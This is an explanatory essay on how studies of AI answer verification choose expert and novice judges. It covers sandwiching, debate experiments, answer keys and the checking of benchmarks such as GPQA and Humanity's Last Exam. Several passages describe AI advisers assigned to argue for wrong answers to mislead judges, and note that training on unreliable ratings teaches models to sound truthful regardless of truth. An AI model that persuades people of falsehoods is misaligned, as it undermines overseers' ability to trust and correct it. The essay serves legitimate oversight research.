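# Comparing Expert and Novice Judges in Studies of AI Answer Verification

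## Why studies compare experts with novices

Studies of AI answer verification measure how well people can tell whether an AI system's answer is correct. Some of these studies give the same answers to people with and without training in the subject and compare how well the two groups judge them. Researchers make this comparison for several reasons, and a single student laboratory report can illustrate most of them.

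Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT six versions of a report on an undergraduate experiment that makes adipic acid from cyclohexene and hydrogen peroxide. One version was sound, and each of the other five contained a planted error. In one of these, Lavinda cut the peroxide from 12.0 mL to about 2.3 mL but left the reported 2.20 g of product unchanged. The reaction uses four molecules of peroxide for every molecule of cyclohexene, so 2.3 mL allows at most about 0.82 g of product. The reported mass was therefore more than two and a half times what the ingredients could have made. Lavinda asked for the yield and a short evaluation, and ChatGPT's first reply did not mention the shortage.

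Now suppose that a chemist and a historian each read that reply. The chemist compares the amounts of the two ingredients out of habit and sees that the peroxide runs out. The historian can check the division and find that 2.20 g is about 55% of the 3.97 g that the cyclohexene alone would allow, which looks like an ordinary result. The historian may be the more careful reader, but doesn't know the four-to-one ratio and has no reason to look for it.

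Asking ChatGPT again would not have rescued the historian. Lavinda followed each first reply with a message that a teaching assistant had found something wrong. For the report with too little peroxide, this brought out the missing calculation. For the sound report it brought out doubts as well, although the correct yield survived. A historian would have met criticism both times, with no way of telling which criticism was deserved. (Lavinda ran each version once, so the case illustrates the problem and says little about how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes.)

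The chemist and the historian are both *judges*, people who decide whether an AI answer is correct. An *expert* is a judge with training or experience in the exact field of the question. A *novice* is a judge without it, even if they are an expert in another field. On a question about the Congress of Vienna, the historian would be the expert and the chemist the novice. The *format* is the form in which the judge sees the AI answer, such as a bare answer, numbered steps, highlighted evidence, or two opposing arguments. The *answer key* is the set of labels that researchers treat as true when they score the judges. *Unaided accuracy* is how often a judge is right before seeing the AI's answer or any explanation. If the chemist and the historian each answered many questions like whether 2.3 mL of peroxide was enough, their unaided accuracy would be better evidence of who knows more chemistry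 than their job titles.

### Weak judges, strong models and the sandwich

Developers train AI models partly on human ratings of their answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

Some raters are already weaker than the systems they might oversee. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers and an AI fact-checker checked the same 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Judged against labels from a separate set of high-quality raters, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the workers 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

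*Scalable oversight* is the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. It is hard to study because researchers can't find out whether a new method of checking answers works if nobody can check the answers themselves.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra observed that GPT-3 had absorbed more about illness than the average internet forum user, yet tended to answer health questions like one. Cotra's proposal, known as *sandwiching*, was to pick tasks where a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. In one example, people fluent in both English and French first train a translation model. People who know only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary,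 then try to get a model to the same standard. Other possible pairs are software engineers and people who cannot code, or economists and people who know very little economics.

These studies need a model that is more capable than the novices but less capable than the experts. If the novices already beat the model, they do not need its help, and their success would not show whether people can oversee a stronger system. If the model beats the experts, nobody can tell whether the novices ended up right. Experts let researchers check the novices' answers afterward, which overseers of future systems may not be able to do.

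The experts also can't help the novices, because a method that depends on a chemist's help is no use where no chemist is good enough. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the first test of the proposal, in simplified form. Novices may use the model however they like but may take no help from the experts, not even written material. The experts assess the result at the end of each cycle. Cotra endorsed the same exclusion in the discussion under her post.

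In that discussion, a sceptical commenter compared the set-up to a business owner hiring a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but the commenter argued that even after centuries of practice, such pairs do not match an owner who is also an expert in contract law. Cotra granted that the problem might be hard to solve without new ideas, but expected attempts at it to produce some. The objection seems a good reason to expect modest results, but not a reason to avoid sandwiching studies, since they can test whether the commenter is right.

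The order can also hold on average but fail on particular questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data of Bowman and colleagues and found signs that people answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the model. With this strategy, a person and a model together can outscore either one alone, even if the person checks nothing. The advantage shrinks as models become able to answer the questions the person can.

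### Three jobs for experts

Experts can do three different jobs in these studies, and each job needs something different from them.

One role of experts in these studies is to supply the answer key. They must be right about every answer, but they can take as long as they need, look things up and consult colleagues. The key often needs to explain what is wrong with an answer, because a judge can reject a flawed answer for a bad reason. For example, a historian might distrust a flawed report on adipic acid because the melting point looked odd. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, most of them with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. In one medical set, the expert annotators passed only 222 of 319 items as unambiguous and ready to use.

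Researchers can also take an answer key from existing sources instead of asking experts. Bowman and colleagues used the labels that came with existing tests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) took true statements about ten scientific and technological developments from specialist sources such as NASA and wrote a plausible false partner for each. No domain expert verified the statements. This is cheaper than hiring experts, but the accuracy of the key depends on how well the researchers read the sources.

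Studies also use experts to measure the *expert ceiling*, the accuracy experts reach on the same task, which is the level novices might reach with help. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) treats the expert's evaluation as an approximate upper bound and judges an oversight method by the remaining gap between novice and expert supervision. Some researchers report the percentage of the gap closed. To measure the ceiling, experts must judge the same answers as the novices, with the same materials and time limit, and their mistakes must count against their accuracy. A chemist who spends a day in the library produces an excellent answer key, but their accuracy is a misleading ceiling for novices who had less time and fewer materials.

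Researchers can also test a format on experts as a second group. Half the chemists and half the historians would read ChatGPT's reply as prose, and the rest would read it as numbered steps. This would help show whether a format that helps novices also helps experts, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Numbered steps might show the historian where the peroxide comes in but merely slow the chemist down. They might even hurt the chemist's judgment, because a chemist who would have seen the shortage at a glance now checks the sums line by line.

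A handful of specialists can write an answer key, but comparing formats within each group takes many more. Specialists are scarce and expensive, so researchers may be tempted to define "expert" more loosely. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment with 455 participants and counts 115 of them as experts because their ratings of their own financial skill fell in the top 30% of the sample. The other 340 are the non-experts. That definition may be adequate for asking whether people who feel competent treat advice differently, but a high self-rating does not qualify someone to write an answer key.

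A panel that writes the answer key cannot then be scored against it, even though experts are so hard to find that researchers may be tempted to have one panel do everything. For example, a panel of chemists might label ten AI answers as correct or incorrect and get the last two wrong, and its labels become the key. A historian judges the same ten and gets six right: the first five and the ninth. When the researchers try a new format, it helps the historian get the tenth right as well. The historian's true score rises from six to seven, but the score against the key falls from six to five.

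| Judge | Really right | Right according to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of chemists | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Historian, old format | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Historian, new format | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The panel's score is perfect by definition, because the panel is being compared with itself. The gap between the chemists and the historian has grown from two answers to four. The new format helped, but it appears harmful because the historian no longer shares one of the panel's mistakes.

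Using some experts for the key and others for the ceiling removes the self-agreement, but not the mistakes that chemists in general tend to make. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) warn in *DeepFact* that agreement among annotators cannot expose a blind spot they all share. They instead recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports, each in a field where the specialist had published, and hid among the claims some whose status the researchers already knew. Most of these were genuine sentences that the researchers knew were now false because they had inserted an error, as Lavinda did with the peroxide.

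The specialists scored 60.8% on the hidden claims. The researchers had planted four unsupported claims for every supported one, so the specialists must have accepted about a quarter of the unsupported claims even if they wrongly rejected every supported one. The reports were long and the work was tiring, so the figure should not be generalized to all experts. Still, it is a reason not to treat one specialist's first verdict as the truth.

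### Less knowledge, hidden information, less time

The novices discussed so far do not know the subject, but many oversight experiments create weak judges in other ways. One commenter on Cotra's post recommended a shortcut of taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or withholding some relevant facts.

Studies of debate, a format in which two debaters argue for opposite answers before a judge, usually create novices by withholding facts from the judge. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. General knowledge didn't help with an invented plot, and in 91% of the debates the judges' initial confidence was within five percentage points of 50%. The same 19 people served as debaters and judges, so the "experts" in each debate were whoever had the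 text. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made non-experts in the same way, and made an AI "expert judge" by giving it the full text.

Time limits work similarly. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Their other task used exam questions on specialised subjects, where most participants lacked the necessary knowledge.

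Only the last of these disadvantages tests expertise, because the others disappear once the judge is given the story or another half-hour. Michael and colleagues noted that if a debate in their study ran on without limit, the debaters could end up quoting the whole story, which would remove the judge's disadvantage. Partly for that reason, they penalized judges slightly for every extra round. The historian already has the whole laboratory report and could keep it for a week, but would still lack the expertise to judge it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, draws the same distinction in general terms. Disclosure can make up for a lack of information, but it does little for someone who cannot process what has been disclosed.

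Evidence also works differently for a judge who lacks expertise than for one who hasn't read the text. When a debater quotes the hidden story, the interface marks the quotation as genuine, and any fluent reader can see what it says and roughly what it proves. When an AI system tells the historian that the reaction needs four molecules of peroxide, the historian understands the sentence but has no idea whether it is true. A format that works by showing the judge the right passage may therefore help a lot with the story but not with the chemistry claim.

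In debate studies, results seem to depend on which disadvantage the researchers gave the judges. In their survey of earlier work, Carro and colleagues report that debate helped judges when the debaters had a text the judges could not see, but without such a text it did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly. Their own experiment used judges who were not specialists in the topics and hid no source text from them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, so debate can also help judges who lack knowledge. However, a well-informed lay reader could follow the arguments, which covered topics such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew. No group of experts read the same debates, so the study cannot show whether debate would have helped or hindered a specialist such as an aerospace engineer.

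## Choosing the two groups and checking that one knows more

Researchers who can pay for specialists must still decide who counts as one, and many do not say how they decided. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning systems papers whose titles included terms such as "domain expert" or "non-expert". In 51 of them the researchers gave no explicit criteria, and for 29 papers Díaz and Smith could not infer a definition. One team described its participants, three graduate students and an undergraduate, as "experts in biology".

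Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged text for research on language processing. The researchers who ran the tasks reported something about the annotators' expertise in 86.5% of them, but mentioned whether the annotators had any training for the task in only 18.7%. The first figure is uncertain because annotator expertise was among the details that human readers of a separate, smaller set of papers found harder to agree on. Researchers reported the least about tasks in which people evaluated a model's output, which include answer checking.

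### What each definition of an expert misses

Most teams that do define an expert use education, a job title or years of work. For *ExpertQA* (2023), a collection of specialist questions with AI answers, researchers recruited 484 people from 26 countries through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies. Participants needed formal education in their field and at least three years' work in it, which should keep out most people who know nothing about the subject. But a chemistry graduate who has spent three years managing a laboratory's purchasing might qualify without having balanced an equation since university, and might miss the shortage of peroxide.

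Credentials are also a poor guide to who is better within a profession. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops with 123 professionals in fields such as medicine, plant quarantine and weed ecology. The participants rated how well they and each other would do on factual questions from their field, then answered between five and ten of them. In every workshop, people with more years of experience got higher ratings from their peers. Yet the ratings barely predicted accuracy. Before any discussion, people with higher ratings were somewhat closer to the truth in four workshops and somewhat further from it in the other two, and none of these relationships was statistically significant. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

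A similar exercise with 76 people, in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found no clear link between accuracy and a person's title, age or type of employer. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were better at judging how far to trust their own estimates. These results are consistent with specialists knowing more about their field than outsiders do, but without testing both, a professor is not clearly a safer choice than a junior colleague.

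Self-ratings take less work than checking credentials, but seem to be a worse way to identify experts. In the workshops of Burgman and colleagues, people's ratings of themselves agreed closely with their peers' ratings (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), so self-ratings were probably not a much better guide to accuracy than peer ratings. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare how expert and novice data scientists use SHAP, a tool that charts how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. When they asked applicants to rate their own AI skills, almost everyone gave themselves high marks, so the ratings could not separate the groups. A paid study gives applicants a reason to exaggerate, and exaggeration may be a bigger problem when researchers recruit in public forums, as Naqvi and colleagues did at first.

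Naqvi and colleagues relied mainly on a scored test of AI knowledge that earlier research had validated. The first round of recruitment produced 400 people with high scores, but interviews revealed that most of them knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers threw out that round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and personal networks, ending up with 12 experts and 11 novices. Scores on unsupervised online tests now partly reflect whether applicants use a chatbot.

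Even with a fair test, researchers have to choose the cut-off. Naqvi and colleagues counted a score of 67% or more as expert and a score between 33% and 66% as novice, partly because this gave them two groups of similar size. In a stronger pool of applicants, a person with 70% might have been classed as a novice. They overrode the score in a few cases after an interview, but did so before the person started the task, so performance on the task could not affect the grouping. A validated test can also measure the wrong thing. Someone with good general knowledge of AI may not be skilled at reading SHAP charts, just as someone with a good mark in general chemistry may not know about oxidation reactions.

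Researchers could avoid these problems by defining the experts as whoever scores best unaided on the study's own questions. This measures exactly the right skill, but it makes the comparison circular, since the experts then beat the novices by definition. It can also select people who were lucky rather than knowledgeable. If 100 people guess on 20 right-or-wrong questions, the best ten will average about 14 correct answers, then about ten on the next 20 questions. Unaided accuracy is better used to check the groups than to form them. The most defensible approach seems to be to recruit by credential in the exact field, then give a short supervised test with questions like those in the study, and never reuse the test questions.

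### Choosing the novices

The choice of novices affects what researchers can conclude as much as the choice of experts, though researchers tend to think about it less. The obvious option is members of the public. If a format helps them check chemistry answers, it will probably help many of the people who ask chatbots chemistry questions. But a gap between them and chemists is hard to attribute to knowledge of chemistry alone, because chemists also tend to have more education, more practice at reading technical prose and perhaps more patience with dull tasks.

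*Validation of educational assessments*, a guide to testing clinical skills, illustrates this with a supposed test of suturing that actually measures sterile technique. Senior doctors would still outscore medical students, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the test measures suturing. Similarly, if the flawed answers in a study of AI answers are also badly written, the chemists may reject them because they read more carefully, and the researchers will attribute this to their knowledge of chemistry.

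Students are closer to the experts in background. Researchers could recruit from several years of a degree to learn roughly how much training a person needs before a format stops helping. But students already know part of the subject, so the gap between the two groups is smaller and harder to detect. The labels "expert" and "novice" are also loose, since the graduate students one team used as biology experts could easily have served as novices in another study.

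Professionals in a nearby field share the experts' methods but lack some of their facts. A biochemist reading the adipic acid report would think of comparing the two ingredients, but might have to look up the four-to-one ratio. Comparing biochemists with organic chemists therefore isolates the effect of narrow, specialised knowledge, although that effect may be too small to measure. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether published experiments would succeed when other laboratories repeated them. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate for studies in their own speciality than for other cancer studies, although the difference could be due to chance. They were also more optimistic about their own speciality, giving a 75% or higher chance of success in 63% of those forecasts, compared with 51% of the others. Forecasting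 is not the same as checking an answer, but specialists checking answers might also be too ready to believe a familiar-sounding claim.

Experts in a distant field, like the historian, are the best novices for most purposes. They resemble the chemists in education and careful reading habits, so a difference between the groups is more likely to come from knowledge of chemistry. The non-experts who tested the science questions in GPQA, a very hard question set, were highly educated people of this kind. Chemists and historians could also both judge chemistry answers and answers about the Congress of Vienna. If each group does better on its own subject, general intelligence or diligence cannot explain the result. The drawbacks are that the study needs two kinds of specialist and reveals little about how a format would work for the general public.

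### Do the experts do better unaided?

However they define the two groups, researchers then need to check that the experts know more about the questions being judged. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, compared 44 fingerprint examiners with 44 novices matched for age, gender and education. Each examiner and their matched novice saw the same 24 difficult pairs of prints, about half of them from the same finger, and the researchers knew the correct answer for every pair. The examiners were right 82.7% of the time and the novices 58.8%.

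Most of that lead came from the pairs that did not match. The examiners recognised 77% of the true matches and the novices 70%, but the examiners rejected 88% of the false matches and the novices only 48%. This distinction matters for AI answers because most of them may be correct. If a model is right 80% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer scores 80% without checking anything. Researchers should therefore measure how often each group accepts right answers separately from how often it rejects wrong ones, where the experts most need to outperform the novices.

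Supposed experts do not always outperform novices. In one study, tutors did no better than novices when unaided. In the study by Naqvi and colleagues, data scientists explored a dataset with SHAP and then took a ten-question quiz, on which the novices scored 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues attribute this to style, since the novices studied every chart while the experts skimmed. They may be right, but with 23 participants the gap could easily be due to chance. Participants could also consult the charts during the quiz, so it did not measure unaided accuracy. These problems do little harm to their study, which was mainly about how people work, but in an experiment on formats they would leave the researchers unsure which group was the expert one.

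The first sandwiching experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, shows how hard it is to ensure that the novices know less than the experts. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers many subjects, and five others answered timed questions about stories. All ten first answered questions with help from a chat model, then answered different questions without it.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
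|---|---|---|
| Participants unaided | 57% | 49% |
| Model asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model with its best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Expert figure from earlier publications | 90% | 94% |

No experts took part. The 90% was an earlier team's estimate of what a committee of experts would score on the exam questions, and the 94% came from people who read the stories without a time limit. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged leaving out experts and described this as a simplification for a first attempt. As a result, the top and bottom rows come from different people working under different conditions.

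The table also leaves out two of the ten participants. One scored 84% on the exam questions unaided and the other 89% on the stories, well above everyone else and above the model. Bowman and colleagues thought the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading, and removed both because the design requires novices who know less than the model. The reasoning is fair, but the unaided questions came last, so the researchers only learned these scores after the experiment. Removing the strongest people also makes the model look more helpful. Someone who starts at 84% can gain at most 16 points, while the four who stayed gained 18 on average. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged this selection effect and called it unavoidable. Screening participants beforehand with other questions would probably have avoided most of it.

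The four who stayed on the exam questions knew quite a lot too. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%, and an unaided score of 57% suggests that they knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. Suppose that, with the model available, they had answered those 43% themselves and accepted whatever the model said about the others. If the model was right on 57% of those, they would have scored about 76%. They actually scored 75%. In principle, the whole gain could have come about without anyone checking a single one of the model's answers. (This is a rough calculation. The model was probably weaker on questions that people found hard, but the participants may also have coaxed better answers out of it than it gave when asked directly.)

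Recchia and colleagues found evidence for this strategy in the transcripts of the conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none, and each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. People presumably talk longer about questions they find hard, so this does not mean that talking to the model did harm. But the participants had credited their success partly to cross-examining the model, and if that had been the main source of the gain, long conversations should have led to right answers more often than they did.

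The story questions showed no such pattern. The participants could not know the plot of an unfamiliar story in advance, so they could answer less from their own knowledge. The rough calculation above predicts a score of 72% here, but the participants scored 77%. They reported asking the model for a quotation and searching the story for it, which is a real way of checking an answer. For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues picked two-option questions on which novices scored only 55% unaided.

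### Can wrong answers fool the novices?

Novices must know less than the experts, but they must also sometimes believe wrong answers, because a format meant to protect people from false arguments cannot show any benefit if nobody falls for them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, non-expert human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after talking to a single AI adviser and 88% after a debate. The single advisers misled the judges often enough for debate to show an improvement.

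Those judges lacked access to a story. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which a New York University team tested whether debate would also work when the judges lacked expertise. The team hired five judges who could not program but had worked on the earlier debate experiments. The judges saw a short piece of Python code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the code would produce. They could also search the web. Half of the rounds were debates between two AI models. In the other half, a single model argued for one of the answers, picked at random.

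The team wanted the judges to do badly with the single adviser, because this would show that the model could exploit their ignorance. In the first pilot, the judges got all ten single-adviser rounds right and eight of the ten debates. After the team switched to much harder programming problems and a different model, the judges still got nine of ten right with a single adviser and eight of ten in debates.

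Only rounds in which the adviser argued for a wrong answer test whether judges can be fooled. The average confidence figures in the write-up imply that there were seven such rounds with a single adviser, five in the first pilot and two in the second, and the judge was not fooled in any of them. The one mistake with a single adviser was to reject a right answer. Seven rounds are too few to conclude much, since judges who fell for three wrong answers in ten would still get all seven right about one time in twelve. But the judges' notes suggest that more rounds would not have helped.

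In one round, the judge worked through the computation and found the answer. In another, the code counted how many sentences in a text began with the word "I", and the text was "Hello world". The adviser had to defend the wrong answer, 1, and cited the function's "broader, metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings". An adviser in the second pilot claimed that 14 is less than 5. A person could reject these claims without knowing Python. The earlier study had also given the judges practice, which may have made them unusually hard to fool.

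Some of the code was therefore too easy for the judges to count as novices on it, and many of the false arguments were too poor to mislead anyone. The model in the second pilot, Claude 3 Opus, refused to help if its instructions implied misleading the judge, and on easy questions it sometimes argued for the right answer instead of the wrong one it was assigned. Harder questions reduced this problem, but the models arguing for the right answer then made more mistakes. The team dropped the project in that form and did not treat it as evidence against debate. That seems right, since a test of debate needs models that can argue at least competently for a wrong answer. The team had not tried using a model without the training that makes it refuse to mislead people.

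Some studies don't need an AI that can argue for falsehoods, though, because wrong answers can fool novices even when nobody defends them. In the fingerprint experiment, novices accepted 52% of the false matches without anyone trying to persuade them. For a study of bare answers or numbered steps, researchers can plant plausible errors and count how many the novices accept. A debate study does need such an AI, because the persuasiveness of the false side is part of what the study tests.

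### Setting the rules before collecting data

If researchers wait for the results before deciding what counts as a failed check, they can explain away almost any result. They can say that a novice who did too well was not really a novice, or that experts who did badly have a different style. Such explanations may well be true, but readers cannot tell whether the researchers would have offered them if the results had gone the other way. The rules below are a reasonable starting point, and the exact numbers matter less than choosing them in advance.

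| Check | Pass | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the groups | Credential and supervised screening test agree | Move or exclude the person before the main task, never afterwards |
| Experts' lead unaided | The 95% interval for the lead lies wholly above 10 points, and experts reject more of the wrong answers | Change the questions or the experts, or stop calling the groups expert and novice |
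| Novices' own knowledge | Unaided accuracy is no more than 10 points above guessing | Use harder questions |
| Foolability | Novices accept at least 30% of wrong answers, over 60 or more trials | Write more plausible errors, or find models that argue better |

The fingerprint experiment would pass the last three of these rules. The examiners led by 24 points, and the novices were only 9 points above guessing and accepted about half of the false matches. The exam questions used by Bowman and colleagues would fail the third rule, because their participants were 32 points above guessing before they saw any output from the model. The second rule is hard to pass in a small study. With groups as small and varied as those of Naqvi and colleagues, the experts would need to lead by about 25 points. The 60 trials in the last row are a minimum. If novices accept 30% of the wrong answers over 60 independent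 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 43%.

Novices are cheaper and easier to find than specialists, so it makes sense to run the last two checks first. If the researchers find in a week of pilot work that the historians can already answer the questions, or that nobody believes the wrong answers, they can rewrite the material before paying any chemists.

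## Finding experts for questions written to be hard

Novices are less likely to already know the answers to harder questions, but fewer people can check those answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 2,500 questions chosen because leading AI models failed them. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Historians, chemists and most biologists cannot answer it. A specialist in bird anatomy might know, but might also need to look at a specimen.

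The person who knows most about such a question is often its author, who cannot check it independently. An author who misremembers a fact when writing the question will probably repeat the mistake when checking it. Authors also know what they meant, so they are unlikely to notice that a question has two readings, and some of them earn money when a question is accepted. Even careful authors can benefit from a second reader. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten research problems from mathematicians who had solved them but not published the proofs. Another expert in the area read each proof for errors and unclear passages, and some of the mathematicians then revised their work.

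### GPQA: experts answer each other's questions

*GPQA*, released in 2023, used 61 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork to write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. All of them had a PhD in their field or were working towards one. Five people besides its writer tried each question, according to aicatnews' *GPQA*, a summary of the paper.

Suppose an organic chemist writes a question about a reaction, with four possible products, and explains why one is right and the others are wrong. Another organic chemist answers the question and comments on its accuracy, clarity and difficulty. The first chemist then revises the question, and a third organic chemist answers the new version. Three people from other fields, perhaps two physicists and a biologist, also try the new version. They may use any website but no AI assistant. They must spend at least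 15 minutes on the question, and the people who did this in practice spent 37 minutes on average.

The author's bonus rose when the other chemists got the question right and when the physicists and the biologist got it wrong. This seems a good incentive, because a badly worded question that everyone gets wrong earns the author less than one that only chemists can answer.

Across all 546 questions, the experts were right 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. The gap between experts and non-experts varied by field.

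| Field | Questions | Experts | Non-experts | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 105 | 66.7% | 43.2% | 23.5 points |
| Physics | 227 | 57.3% | 32.5% | 24.8 points |
| Chemistry | 214 | 72.0% | 31.4% | 40.6 points |

Chemistry looks like the best of the three subjects for comparing experts with novices. On the biology questions, outsiders with a search engine beat guessing by 18 points, so those questions would fail the rule suggested earlier that novices should score no more than 10 points above guessing.

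A score of 65% is low for people answering questions in their own field. When an expert disagrees with the author, either of them could be wrong, or the question could be ambiguous. The team read what the experts wrote afterwards and found that in about a quarter of the disagreements, the expert described a mistake of their own. A quarter of 35% is about 9%, so counting these cases as agreement raises the score from 65% to 74%. The other 26% includes both faulty questions and mistakes that the experts did not admit. The 74% may also be slightly too high, because the experts had seen the author's answer before conceding, and some may have conceded too easily.

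Agreement does not prove that a question is sound either. In one question on quantum computing, the author applied a technical term to the wrong kind of object, and the first expert to check it agreed with the author's answer. The next expert pointed out the mistake, but it stayed in the question because authors revised their questions only once, after the first check.

The process cost about $120,000, and the experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. That is about $220 for each of the 546 questions. The strictest subset, GPQA Diamond, has only 198 questions, on which both experts had to agree with the author in the end and at least two of the three non-experts had to be wrong. If the whole cost is charged to those 198, each one cost about $600. (Expert scores on this subset are flattering, because the team chose it partly for the experts' success.)

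The rule against AI assistants has become much harder to enforce since 2023. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists the top three models at about 95% on the subset as of September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Anyone who secretly asked a chatbot, expert or not, would now look like an outstanding expert, so a team repeating GPQA's process today would need to supervise both groups.

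### Humanity's Last Exam: more subjects, lighter checks

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to include questions from over a hundred subjects, including classical ballet and marine biology, so hiring a few dozen contractors to check each other's work was not an option. Anyone with the relevant knowledge could submit questions, and nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. The 50 best questions won $5,000 each, the next 500 won $500 each, and everyone with an accepted question could be a co-author of the paper.

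Question writers first had to try their questions on several leading models. To pass, a short-answer question had to be one that every model got wrong, while a multiple-choice question could be one that a single model got right, in case it had guessed. The writers made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

This filter lets in a disproportionate number of mistakes. Suppose authors try 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the 190 they fail get through. The models will rarely match a wrong official answer, so nearly all of the 50 get through as well. Faulty questions rise from 5% of those tried to about 21% of those that get through. The organisers therefore needed reviewers who would catch wrong answers.

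The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own fields. They scored each question on whether it was original, precise and difficult enough, and suggested improvements. But Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes. They told reviewers that the average review took three to five minutes and that they could leave the answer unchecked if they lacked the knowledge. Reviewers could also mark a question "Unsure". In a second round, the organisers and the most thorough of these reviewers picked the best questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that 13,000 submissions were narrowed to 6,000 candidates and then to the 2,500 public questions.

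This was closer to editing than to checking answers. Expert audits of sample questions before release suggested that roughly 15% of the public set was open to dispute. The organisers acknowledged the limitation, offered rewards for error reports after release, and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full.

The organisers did not need to check all 13,000 submissions in full, though the lighter review probably seemed unavoidable with so many. At GPQA's rates, two experts spending 15 minutes each would cost about $50 a question, or $650,000 for every submission, which is more than the whole prize fund. Checking only the 2,500 questions that ended up in the public set would have cost about $125,000, though many would surely take longer than 15 minutes, and some subjects have few experts to hire. A team with many submissions should probably use quick reviews to discard the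 weak ones and save full checks for the rest.

*FrontierScience* (2026), a set of science questions, had a stricter review than this. An independent expert read each question with its answer and solution, and the team discarded the question if its writer and the reviewer could not agree. Open-ended research questions had two such reviews. But these reviewers saw the answer from the start, whereas GPQA's experts had to produce their own. Reading a solution is faster than solving the problem first, but it is a weaker check. A chemist who reads that 2.20 g of adipic acid is a 55% yield, with the division laid out correctly, may accept it. A chemist who has to calculate the yield from the ingredients is more likely to notice that the peroxide runs out.

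*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later effort to recheck and repair Humanity's Last Exam, used experts recruited by two outside suppliers. Reviewers with doctoral-level expertise handled the contentious cases. Most of the experts had master's or doctoral-level training in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine or computer science, which together make up about 78% of the exam. The rest includes a question about closed syllables in a Hebrew psalm, which needs a different kind of expert.

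### A second set of experts for GPQA

Two experts besides the author had already reviewed each GPQA Diamond question, so the set is a good test of whether more checking finds problems. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues recruited 20 validators to work through all 198 questions. Seventeen had a PhD in a field relevant to their questions, and the other three had a master's degree or had completed part of a PhD. When validators said they lacked the expertise for a question, the researchers reassigned it.

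The researchers marked seven questions, about 3.5% of the set, as unreliable based on the validators' disagreements with the original authors. For several of these, one of GPQA's own experts had already expressed doubt. The remaining 191 questions became GPQA Diamond Plus.

The validators also reviewed 191 solutions that a language model had drafted in numbered steps from the authors' explanations. They revised or rewrote 45 and were confident that 143 were sound. For the other three, they were confident that the model had added no new errors but would not say whether the original reasoning was right. Declining to judge these three was more useful to the researchers than guessing, because they know which solutions still need checking.

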